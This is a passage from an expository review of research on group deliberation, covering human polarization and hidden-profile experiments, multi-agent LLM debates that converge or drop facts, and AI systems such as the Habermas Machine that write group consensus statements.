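The best-known political demonstration that discussion can make a group more extreme is a Colorado experiment reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007). It brought together 63 citizens from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

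Members also gave their opinions anonymously before and after the discussion. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010) reports that even these anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike, so a secret ballot after the meeting would have recovered only part of the earlier disagreement. Each city lost mostly dissent about values, such as a Boulder liberal's doubts about affirmative action. The experiment had 63 participants and no mixed groups, so it cannot show what would have happened if people from the two cities had talked to each other.

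Deliberative polls come closer to answering that. The political scientist James Fishkin designed them to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. Organisers invite a random sample of the population, send everyone balanced briefing papers and assign people to small groups at random. Trained moderators try to keep anyone from dominating. Participants question experts from opposing sides and, at the end, fill in a private questionnaire. Fishkin and other organisers report that opinions often change, but that groups do not consistently move further in the direction they first leaned.

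The polls differ from the Colorado experiment in at least four ways:

- The groups are mixed, so someone is usually there to give the other side's reasons.
- The briefing papers and experts supply reasons that no member may have known.
- The moderator draws out people who might otherwise say nothing.
- The groups do not have to agree on anything, whereas the Colorado groups tried to reach a shared position.

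Mixing people at random balances larger groups more reliably. If a town is evenly divided, about 22% of randomly chosen groups of six will still have at least five members on the same side. In groups of 15, a more typical size for a deliberative poll, only about 4% will have 12 or more on the same side. If four-fifths of the town agree, though, most random groups will be lopsided at any size, and the briefing papers and moderators have to make up for the imbalance.

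Organisers use these features together, so a successful poll does not reveal which of them mattered. The effect of the discussion is also hard to isolate, because people read and talk to friends once they know they will take part. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues addressed the second problem with an experiment inside a poll in New Haven, Connecticut. Half of the participants discussed an airport expansion first and then whether towns should share tax revenue, while the other half discussed the issues in the opposite order. Halfway through, each half had discussed only one issue, so its views on that issue could be compared with those of people who had not yet discussed it. Discussion changed views much more on revenue sharing, which few residents had thought about, than on the airport, where many had already made up their minds.

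### Do groups of model agents polarize?

The largest set of simulated debates comes from *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 2,500 debates on five issues, including basic income and the death penalty. Some agents argued for a proposal and others against it. In each of three rounds, a neutral agent running on GPT-4o chose the most persuasive debater. When two debaters faced one and all three used the same model, the neutral agent sided with the larger camp about 62% to 65% of the time.

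Choi and colleagues interpret this as conformity to the majority. But conformity isn't needed to explain the result, because a judge who picked one of the three debaters at random would side with the majority 67% of the time. The quality of the debaters mattered more. A single agent using a larger model won about 62% of rounds against two agents using a smaller one, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

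The study offers little evidence of polarization. Its one example is a debate over elite schools, with eight agents on one side and one on the other. The first speaker in the majority wanted to balance elite and public education, and the fourth wanted to abolish elite schools. But these were different agents, and all eight in the majority had instructions to argue for the same side, so the example does not show that any of them changed its position.

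Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gives a more precise account, borrowed from the physics of magnets. Agents choose between two options, which count as +1 and −1, and after each round they see one another's choices. The group's average then follows a simple rule:

next average = tanh(K × current average + b)

The function tanh converts any number to one between −1 and +1. The number b is each agent's own bias, and K is how strongly the other agents' choices influence it. Both are measured relative to how random the agent's choices are. Suppose the bias is so slight that 50.5% of agents would pick the favoured option if they ignored one another. Starting from an even split, a very large group would settle as follows.

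| Pull of the others (K) | Share choosing the favoured option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 1.5 | 93% |

A slight bias stays slight when K is below about 1, but above that the agents' influence on one another turns it into near-unanimity. Real debates involve perhaps three to ten agents, and chance matters more in groups that small, so the model predicts a gradual rise as K increases instead of a sudden jump.

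Okawa's experiments broadly fit this prediction. In some, agents chose between two meaningless symbols. In others, they decided whether Jane or John should get a set of tasks. Neither choice had a right answer, so any consistent leaning was a bias. When Okawa lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, weak leanings grew into near-unanimity within a few rounds. In a more realistic test, ten agents built share portfolios, and at low temperatures they quickly agreed to concentrate on American companies. Some GPT models, however, showed little or no tendency to follow the other agents. Most of the models tested dated from 2024 and 2025.

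With only two options, no agent can take a more extreme position than it already holds. The average moves because agents in the minority switch sides, the process Lamm and colleagues suspected in people. The agents saw each other's choices but no arguments, so a lopsided set of arguments cannot have caused the shift.

Raising the temperature made the groups less likely to settle on a biased answer, but this remedy is limited because an agent that picks John at random cannot give the other agents a reason for its choice. Mixing models is more promising because their different biases partly cancel out. On the scale from −1 to +1, groups of three identical models ended between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the bias Okawa introduced, while mixed groups ended between −0.5 and 0.2.

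### Groups that start out agreeing

Model groups behave differently on questions with more room for disagreement. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) used 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, including climate policy and bioethics. Groups of five agents rated statements and ranked policies before and after discussing a topic, as the assembly members had done. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A third of the 1,980 runs left out the discussion for comparison. Flechtner measured a group's diversity as the average distance between two members' answers.

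| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| People in citizens' assemblies | 18.8 | 17.6 |
| Model agents, simple instructions | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Model agents told the norms of good deliberation | 6.5 | 6.8 |

People moved closer together, while the agents drifted slightly apart. This measure does not show whether either group's average became more extreme, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Okawa's result. The groups differed more strikingly at the start, when the agents were about a third as diverse as the people. This may be partly because Flechtner set the temperature to zero, which makes copies of one model answer more alike. But even groups that drew each agent from a different company's models began at only about 9.5, half the human figure. Flechtner suggests that the models share views because they were trained in similar ways on overlapping text.

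A group of agents that starts out this uniform has few minority views to lose, so a low count of abandoned views doesn't show that discussion among models is safer for dissent than discussion among people. The assembly meetings narrowed the disagreement among people but left most of it in place, and afterward the people were still more than two and a half times as far apart as the agents.

If the hospital replaces its five reviewers with five copies of a model, and none of them notices that the allergy warnings will be off all weekend, nobody raises the pharmacist's objection, even though no agent gave way and no vote overrode anyone. The five approvals are also weak evidence, because copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things. When the agents discuss the clinic, they may all fail to think of the patient who can come only on a Saturday, and discussion cannot bring out a concern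 that nobody in the group has.

Someone reading the transcripts would not necessarily notice this. Flechtner's agents scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of how respectful and well justified a discussion is, compared with 2.98 for people at a European deliberative poll. The agents acknowledged one another's points and built elaborate proposals together, but different agents rarely defended incompatible positions.

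Flechtner also tried to add the missing disagreement by giving each agent, in 60 further discussions, a set of values drawn from a cluster of real assembly members. Starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, so instructions can make models disagree. After discussion, the agents agreed more about which considerations mattered but no more about which policies they preferred, whereas people in the assemblies had come to agree more about both, especially the policies. The trial covered only three topics and two models.

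## Does a group use what only one member knows?

Five copies of one model may all lack the same knowledge. People usually know different things, which is one of the main reasons to have a group make a decision, but the group benefits only if its members share what they know.

Suppose three people at the hospital must choose between two suppliers for the new record system. All three know the same four points in supplier B's favour. Supplier A has seven points in its favour. All three people know one of these, and each person also knows two that the others do not. All the points matter equally.

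| Member | Points known for A | Points known for B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | B |
| Second | 3 | 4 | B |
| Third | 3 | 4 | B |
| All three together | 7 | 4 | A |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a decision task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. Without discussion, all three would vote for the worse supplier, so no way of counting their votes could prevent the mistake. A short discussion could. If each person mentions one of the two points that nobody else knows, all three will know five points for A and four for B.

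In the earlier example of group polarization, members had different reasons for the option they already preferred, so sharing those reasons made the group more confident. In a hidden profile, the reasons that differ from member to member support another option, so sharing them should change the members' minds.

The numbers come from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). The paper also describes three other ways to divide the same 11 points. In all three, every member prefers A from the start, so the group would lose nothing by skipping the discussion. Hidden-profile experiments therefore test groups in the situation where they most need to talk, and the failure rates in these experiments are not estimates of how often committees in general fail.

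### Choosing a student president

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, students in groups of four chose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each of the other two had four good and four bad. In 18 groups every member read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A.

In the other groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of its bad ones. The four members together still had every fact, and each had been told that the others might know things they did not. Only 18% of the 38 groups that reached a decision chose A.

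Discussion did not correct the members' first impressions. When the material they read favoured B, 25% of the students preferred A before talking and 20% afterwards, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%. Seven groups with divided facts chose A, but each included at least two members who had preferred A from the start. After the discussion, members of groups with divided facts remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read, but not significantly more of its bad ones.

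Many later experiments produced the same result. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of 65 studies. Groups discussed substantially more shared than unshared information, and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the facts.

### Why the facts stay hidden

Stasser and Titus attributed the failure partly to chance. Suppose each of three people has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one person knows then has a 40% chance of coming up, while a fact that all three know has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³). People also tend to mention facts that support the option they prefer. In a hidden profile, both effects make the facts that matter most less likely to come up.

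A second explanation, proposed by Gigone and Hastie in 1993, is that members use the meeting to bargain over their first preferences instead of comparing what they know. In the supplier example, all three would say "B", so they would have nothing to bargain over and the meeting could end.

Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found a cause of failure that would remain even if groups avoided both problems. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) describes the 2003 experiment, which tested people individually. Each participant read some of the facts, formed a preference, and then read an invented transcript in which the members of a group mentioned every fact but reached no decision. Few of those who had started with misleading facts chose the best option. They judged facts that supported their first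 choice to be better than facts that contradicted it, which helped to explain why they stuck to it. This bias may not have been deliberate, because people may examine a fact more closely when it conflicts with what they believe, and so find more faults in it.

The invented transcript still had some features of a group discussion. For example, when someone mentioned a shared fact, the other members confirmed it, which can make a fact seem more reliable. Faulmüller and colleagues therefore ran one experiment in which the others' confirmations did not favour the participant's own choice, and another without the conversational format. The bias persisted in both. The researchers estimated that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if their members exchanged every relevant fact and worked together perfectly.

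If the pharmacist mentions the missing allergy warnings, colleagues who already favour the weekend move may thus look for faults in the report. But the objection can affect the decision only if the group hears it. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts, yet only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

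### When members disagree beforehand

Groups did not share more when their members were meant to start out divided between the two worse candidates, although Stasser and Titus had expected them to. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% of those meant to agree, and the difference was not significant. However, the researchers could influence students' preferences only through what they gave them to read, and many students did not form the intended preference.

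Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, solved this problem by asking students for their preferences first and then using those preferences to form groups of three. Each group had to agree unanimously on which of four candidates an airline should hire as a pilot. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. But each member initially knew three good and three bad points about the best candidate, and four good and two bad points about each of the others. The groups knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member had some facts the others did not.

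| Members before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Had read all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped groups choose the best candidate even when no member initially preferred that candidate, but the difference was barely statistically significant and about three-quarters of these groups still failed. Groups with one correct member succeeded much more often, even though that member could not have won a vote. The experimenters could not assign people to prefer the best candidate, so those who did may also have been better judges. It made no difference whether two members agreed against a third or all three preferred different candidates.

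Groups that started out disagreeing talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that started out agreeing. One of the groups that agreed exchanged no facts. The result fits Nemeth's claim that even a mistaken minority can help a group, but based on their analysis, the researchers attributed the gain mainly to longer and fuller discussion, and only weakly to less biased discussion.

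Across all the groups with divided facts, members mentioned 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the unshared ones. A member who heard just a third of the others' unshared facts and simply counted good and bad points would have ranked the best candidate first. So many of the groups that failed had probably exchanged enough facts to succeed. Their members may have discounted what they heard, as in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiments, or forgotten it, since they no longer had their information sheets. In a later review, *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) conclude that groups need to handle information more intensively and more impartially, both when they discuss it and when they think it over.

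### Model agents with a fact each

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for language models. In one of them, four agents play village leaders who must decide where to evacuate. All four know that hotels in West City and volunteers in East Town are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others do not:

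- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

Together, these facts rule out both towns and leave the road to North Hill. But no agent starts with an objection it could raise to either town. Similarly, one hospital reviewer might know that the old allergy warnings stop on Friday and another that the new ones start on Monday, without either realising that there is a gap.

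Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 write 200 more. They kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when they had all the facts and rarely solved when they had only some. Across 15 models from 2025 or earlier, agents with the facts divided among them gave the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67% in groups and 98% alone with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion.

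People did somewhat better than the agents. On the three tasks the researchers wrote themselves, discussion in groups of four raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, and people who had all the facts from the start scored 60.4%. Discussion raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8% to 23.3%, and agents with all the facts scored 73.3%. Discussion therefore gave people about half the benefit of full information and the agents less than a third.

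The agents failed mainly because they didn't share what they knew. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 3.7% in ordinary discussion but 92.6% when the researchers automatically added everything each agent knew to its first message. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the score rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. By contrast, Faulmüller and colleagues estimated that nearly half of human groups would fail even after a full exchange. This is weak evidence that models are less attached than people to their first preferences, because the tasks also differ. In most of HiddenBench, the combined facts are meant to rule out every wrong option, whereas choosing a pilot requires weighing good points against bad ones.

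Adding agents did not help. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups were tested on only a few tasks, which were different from those given to the smaller groups. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew raised their accuracy to 47% on the three tasks that people had also tried.

A more specific procedure worked better on the set of 18 tasks. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents did not have to know which of their facts were new to the others. Each then summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80%. One Gemini model improved from 17% to 73%, and another from 4% to 74%.

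### Facts that drop out as agents converge

In HiddenBench, many important facts never enter the discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether facts that agents state at the start stay in the discussion. Its method, DelibTrace, splits the background to a question into short factual statements and checks after each round which ones still appear in at least one agent's latest response. GPT-5 marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone would understand or judge the issue.

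The questions came from 710 personal disputes in which human raters disagreed about whether the writer was in the wrong, and from 1,044 news articles about public issues. Each agent was given some of the facts and told to start from yes or no. Before discussion, the agents' statements together contained nearly all the critical facts. The table shows how many remained after three rounds in which each agent saw all the others' responses.

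| Model | Critical facts left: personal disputes | Critical facts left: news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% | 72% |

Talking to one another caused much of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents went through three rounds on the news questions without seeing one another's responses, they dropped 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% in discussion. The facts the agents kept tended to be more general than those they dropped.

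But DelibTrace measures what agents repeat, and an agent can take a fact into account in round one without restating it in round three. A good summary also leaves things out. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that future work needs to separate useful compression from harmful loss.

The researchers offer two signs that some of the loss was harmful. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining at the end would give a misleading picture in 65% of the personal disputes and 58% of the news cases. In a separate test, the researchers used disputes that had an uncontroversial answer and that a single model with the full background had judged correctly. After discussion, the agents judged 19% of them incorrectly. It is hard to attribute all of these errors to lost facts, because the researchers had picked cases the model got right the first time, and a second attempt might have produced some errors even with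 every fact available.

The agents' positions became more alike as the discussion went on. The final majority matched the answer that the same model gave when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on who could see whose responses. Most of the questions were about values and had no known right answer. The agents were often returning to the view their model favoured, whatever position the experimenters had assigned them.

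Telling agents to be stubborn kept more of them on opposite sides but hardly changed how many facts survived. A minority's view could therefore survive while some of the reasons for it were lost, and checking only whether the agents still disagreed would not have revealed that loss.

Mixing models from three companies looked more promising. These groups kept 60% of the critical news facts, compared with 36% for groups that mixed GPT versions. But GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept an average of 56% when each was grouped only with copies of itself, so most of the improvement may come from including models that drop fewer facts.

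### Steering the discussion

Babu and colleagues' system, Consilience, tries to bring out missing facts by deciding after each message who should speak next and what to ask. Each agent privately reports a probability for each answer. The system combines these reports with estimates of how repetitive the last message was and how much new evidence it contained. It treats agreement as premature if, early in the discussion, the leading answer has more than 70% support and the last message added little evidence.

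The system then asks an agent to do one of four things: challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned, or share a few facts that help to decide between the answers. The first two requests go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's average. The last two go to the agent that has spoken least, so a pharmacist who had said nothing would probably get one of these.

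On HiddenBench, the version that chose requests by fixed rules averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model in that test, accuracy rose from 43% to 100%. The 83% average also exceeded the 70% that agents scored when they had all the facts but did not discuss them. This can happen because a model may overlook or confuse facts it receives all at once.

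The gains were smaller on a second set of problems, about planning group travel, where taking turns produced 50% accuracy and the best version of Consilience 67%. A version that used only five HiddenBench tasks to learn which request to make averaged 73% on the other 60, so the method does not depend on having seen the same problems before.

Consilience also comes with a limited statistical guarantee. Before acting, the system tries each possible request in a separate copy of the discussion and scores the results by its own measure of a healthy discussion. If its first choice scores too far below the best one, the system replaces it. The guarantee is that the first choice will usually score within the allowed distance of the best in any given round. Babu and colleagues state that this does not guarantee a correct final answer, or good choices in every round of a discussion. The check doesn't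 seem to add much accuracy, since the fixed rules averaged 82% on the same 12 models without it. Trying every request also takes extra computation that is not counted in the length of the final discussion.

Taking turns is also a weak baseline. Li and colleagues' simple procedure had already raised three models' scores to between 73% and 80% on some of the same tasks, without a controller. The two teams used different models and different sets of tasks, so their results do not show how much the more elaborate system adds.

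HiddenBench also favours both repairs because it was built from problems on which agents' first impressions are usually wrong, so any method that challenges early agreement will tend to do well. When the first impression is right, the same challenge could lead agents away from it, and results on HiddenBench cannot show how often that would happen.

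## Do statements written for group approval leave out the minority?

Many groups end their discussions with a text, such as a committee's recommendation or a joint declaration, rather than the right or wrong choice that ends a hidden profile task. The wording of that text determines which views reach people outside the group. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained language models to write group statements, using members' approval as the measure of success. A model trained this way might write statements that please four members of a group and ignore the fifth.

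### Withholding one member's opinion

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built an early system of this kind from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. Groups of four or five people in Britain wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. The model drafted statements from these opinions, and each member rated their agreement with every statement and its quality, both from 1 to 7.

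The researchers trained the language model to imitate statements that had scored highly for quality, whatever position those statements took. They used the agreement ratings to train a reward model, which predicts from a person's opinion how much they will agree with a draft. The finished system writes 16 drafts and returns the one with the highest predicted average agreement. When the system instead chose the draft that best suited the least satisfied member, people's ratings did not reliably change.

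Participants preferred their favourite statement from the model to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time. In 41% of rounds where members began on different sides, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

High approval might only mean that the model had found wording that almost anyone would like. To check, the researchers looked at statements for which the system had silently left out one or two of a group's five opinions. Members whose opinions were left out agreed with these statements 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale than the other members did, but rated their quality about the same.

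Bakker and colleagues took this as evidence that the statements reflect the particular opinions that go into them. The excluded members agreed less with the statements but did not find them any worse, so a chair who asked only whether a statement was well written would not have noticed the omission. The half-point gap probably understates what a lone objector loses. The researchers did not exclude people based on their views, so many of those excluded had allies whose opinions the model did see. In about half of the rounds, all the members were on the same side from the start.

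One of the paper's examples, which the researchers picked at random from the divided groups, concerns lowering speed limits. One participant was in favour because slower driving would cut pollution, tyre dust and road deaths and would barely lengthen journeys. The other two were mostly content with the limits, though one wanted lower ones in built-up areas. The model's statement described the current limits as appropriate and called for stricter enforcement near schools and more public education about how speed affects fuel use and pollution. It left out the first participant's conclusion and the points about tyre dust, deaths and journey times. It mentioned pollution only as a topic for public education, not as a reason to lower the limits.

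Bakker and colleagues warned that someone might misrepresent the minority by presenting such a statement as the group's unanimous view. They also warned that the system does not check facts.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed the idea into the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Members of a group, usually five people, never talk to one another. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

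1. Each member privately writes an opinion, about 65 words long on average.
2. A version of Chinchilla drafts 16 candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A smaller reward model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
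5. The members rank these statements themselves, and a real election picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. The members rank these too, and then say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

Both kinds of election use the Schulze method, which starts from head-to-head comparisons. When these form a circle, the method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its victory with the fewest votes. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beat B with 12 votes, B beat C with 13 and C beat A with 15. B's chain to A, through C, is rated 13, which beats the 12 for A's direct victory over B. B also finishes ahead of C, by 13 to 12, and wins. The method also keeps near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote. But if four members of a group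 of five prefer one statement to every other, it wins however much the fifth dislikes it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus. Outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in whether the two sets of statements included the minority's view. Group members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. In a further experiment, groups ranked revisions based on the critiques above revisions written without them.

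### Minorities gained weight but lost members

The members started out on different sides in 77% of the 1,047 rounds in the main experiments. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much of each statement's position came from the minority and counted how many people ended up on each side.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Minority's average share of the group | 29% |
| Minority weight in the first statements | 0.29 |
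| Minority weight in the revised statements | 0.36 |
| Rounds in which the majority grew | 29–32% |
| Rounds in which the minority grew | 20–26% |

On average, minority opinions had a weight equal to the minority's share of the group in the first statements and a higher weight in the revised ones. This is probably because the first statements suited the majority, so the minority pushed for most of the changes. Allowing for sampling error, the true minority weight in the revised statements could be from about 0.30 to 0.42.

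Even so, people moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The counts understate this tendency, because when a group has a majority, fewer people are left to join it. In a group split four to one, only one person can join the majority, but four can join the minority.

These results are compatible, because a compromise can favour the minority and still require it to move further than the majority. If the majority's view is at 0 and the minority's is at 1, a statement that gives the minority a weight of 0.36 sits at 0.36, which is 0.36 from the majority and 0.64 from the minority. If everyone then moves 80% of the way towards the statement, the majority ends at 0.29 and the minority at 0.49, which puts everyone on the majority's side of the midpoint. This can't be the whole explanation, because groups that saw more majority-leaning statements should then have moved further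 towards the majority, and Tessler and colleagues found no sign of that.

The statements seem to have caused people to converge. In one group of experiments, the proportion of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. When other participants read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, their groups did not become more united. The participants gave their answers privately, so they had less reason to agree just to please the others. In two-thirds of rounds, they said the final statement expressed their view better than their own original opinion did.

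The leading view did not always gain support. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, so a minority view became a majority one. Views on Brexit, where many people had firm opinions, did not change.

This evidence doesn't show whether the minorities were right to change their minds, because the questions, on matters such as the voting age, had no known answers. Someone who gave up an opinion because a statement combined everyone's concerns well has lost nothing that needed protecting. But the group has lost valuable dissent if the statement merely made the majority's position sound reasonable, and the ratings look the same in either case.

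### A position without its reasons

The minority weight depends on reducing each text to a single number. A program called a sentence encoder turned every opinion and statement into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. For each question, Tessler and colleagues also encoded one sentence that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed. They drew a line between the two and recorded where each text fell along it. They then calculated which mix of the members' positions best matched the position of the group's statement. In simplified form:

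statement's position = (1 − w) × majority's average position + w × minority's average position

Suppose the majority's opinions average 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the minority's average 80. A minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 37.4, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 41.6.

People's positions on the line matched their own ratings of the proposals fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64, so the method captures something about which side a text is on. But it discards everything else in the text, including the reasons. The hospital group might write that it supports the weekend move provided that managers handle the risks carefully, or provided that the allergy warnings stay on throughout. Both versions express support with a reservation, so they could fall at almost the same point on the line, but the director would learn what is wrong with the schedule only from the second.

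The weight of 0.36 is an average across hundreds of groups, so the minority may have had no influence in some of them. The blocking power that Chooi and colleagues propose would apply in those groups too.

### Summaries of a thousand opinions

A larger test with newer models produced less favourable results for minorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, along with 4,500 people's judgements of model-written summaries. The researchers used these judgements to train an automatic judge that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents one person's opinion.

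To study minorities, they collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who said yes as a minority. All 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, represented this minority less well than they represented the other participants. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by only 0.07.

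People can be wrong about whether others share their views, so the researchers also looked for statistically unusual opinions. They again used a sentence encoder, this time to compare each opinion with others on the same side of the tariff question or on the same topic within the AI question, and picked out those least like their neighbours. The gap for these opinions averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers instead picked the same proportions of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in size between the two groups did not cause the larger gaps.

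The two minorities overlapped by less than 10%. One person who felt out of step had written that it was too early to say whether tariffs would help, which many others had also said. Another, who did not claim to hold a minority view, thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. The second person had reached a common conclusion for a rare reason. The statistical method therefore comes closer to testing whether unusual reasons survive than dividing people by whether they agree or disagree.

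A summary of 1,000 opinions cannot mention everything, such as one person's unusual opinion that AI helped with brewing kombucha, so a low score is not always a fault. The scores also come from the automatic judge, not from the people who wrote the opinions. They correlated at about 0.48 with human judgements, which is moderate, though far better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model. If the judge handles unusual or hesitant writing badly, it may understate how well summaries represent such opinions, and comparison with the random groups could not reveal that error.

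These models were summarising and were not rewarded for winning approval, so consensus-seeking cannot explain the gap. The Habermas Machine works with five opinions instead of 1,000, its developers trained it on members' reactions, and it lets members object to a draft. Those objections cannot account for all of the difference in results, because even its first statements, written before members could object, gave minorities their full share.

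### Is agreement bought with vagueness?

An easy way to write a statement everyone can sign is to make it vague. If the hospital committee declares that "patients should keep good access to care during the move", both camps can sign it while still disagreeing about Saturday.

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested whether vague statements win broader support. They measured ambiguity by how much people disagree about what a text implies in particular cases. Raters might decide, for example, whether the committee's sentence permits the hospital to close the clinic but keep a telephone line open. If a proportion p of the raters say yes, the disagreement on that case is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the raters split evenly, 0.36 when they split 90 to 10, and 0 when they all agree. A text's ambiguity is the average disagreement over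 many cases.

Researchers measured the ambiguity of statements in four public consultations on Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. One consultation was about ride-hailing in Taiwan, and the others were about climate policy in Austria. Each had two main camps, and the researchers counted a statement's support as its approval rate in the camp that liked it less. More ambiguous statements did not get reliably broader support in any of the four consultations.

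The result was similar for statements from the Habermas Machine. In groups with members on both sides, strong agreement was less common with vaguer statements and mild agreement or neutrality was more common, while disagreement hardly changed. Vagueness seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without persuading opponents.

The evidence has weaknesses. Language models wrote the cases and served as the raters, and their scores correlated at only 0.48 with human scores in the one subject where Dong and colleagues compared them. The researchers did not control for the length of the statements or other differences between vague and precise ones. One of the researchers, Michiel Bakker, also helped build the Habermas Machine.

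Even if vague statements win no extra approval, a system designed to find agreement might still write vaguer statements than the group's members would. The Habermas Machine data also cannot rule this out, because the system wrote every statement in the comparison.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that second possibility. Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and uses them to write opinions and rank candidate statements. The Schulze method then picks a winner from these rankings. For ten deliberations, the researchers compared the winning statements with statements produced in other ways from the same opinions. Two language models judged how specific each statement was, and whether it represented each user better than a basic statement that a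 model had written in one attempt.

| Method | Represents users better than the basic statement (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Specific enough to act on, 1–5 (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model, basic instructions | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that trying to represent everyone makes a statement more generic, because naming a deadline or a responsible body means taking a position that some people reject. The trade-off between representation and specificity was sharp in the GPT judge's scores but slight in the Claude judge's, where the specific statement represented users almost as well as the winning one. The agents' own statements were also slightly more specific than the basic statement written by a single model, so voting did not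 make the text vaguer.

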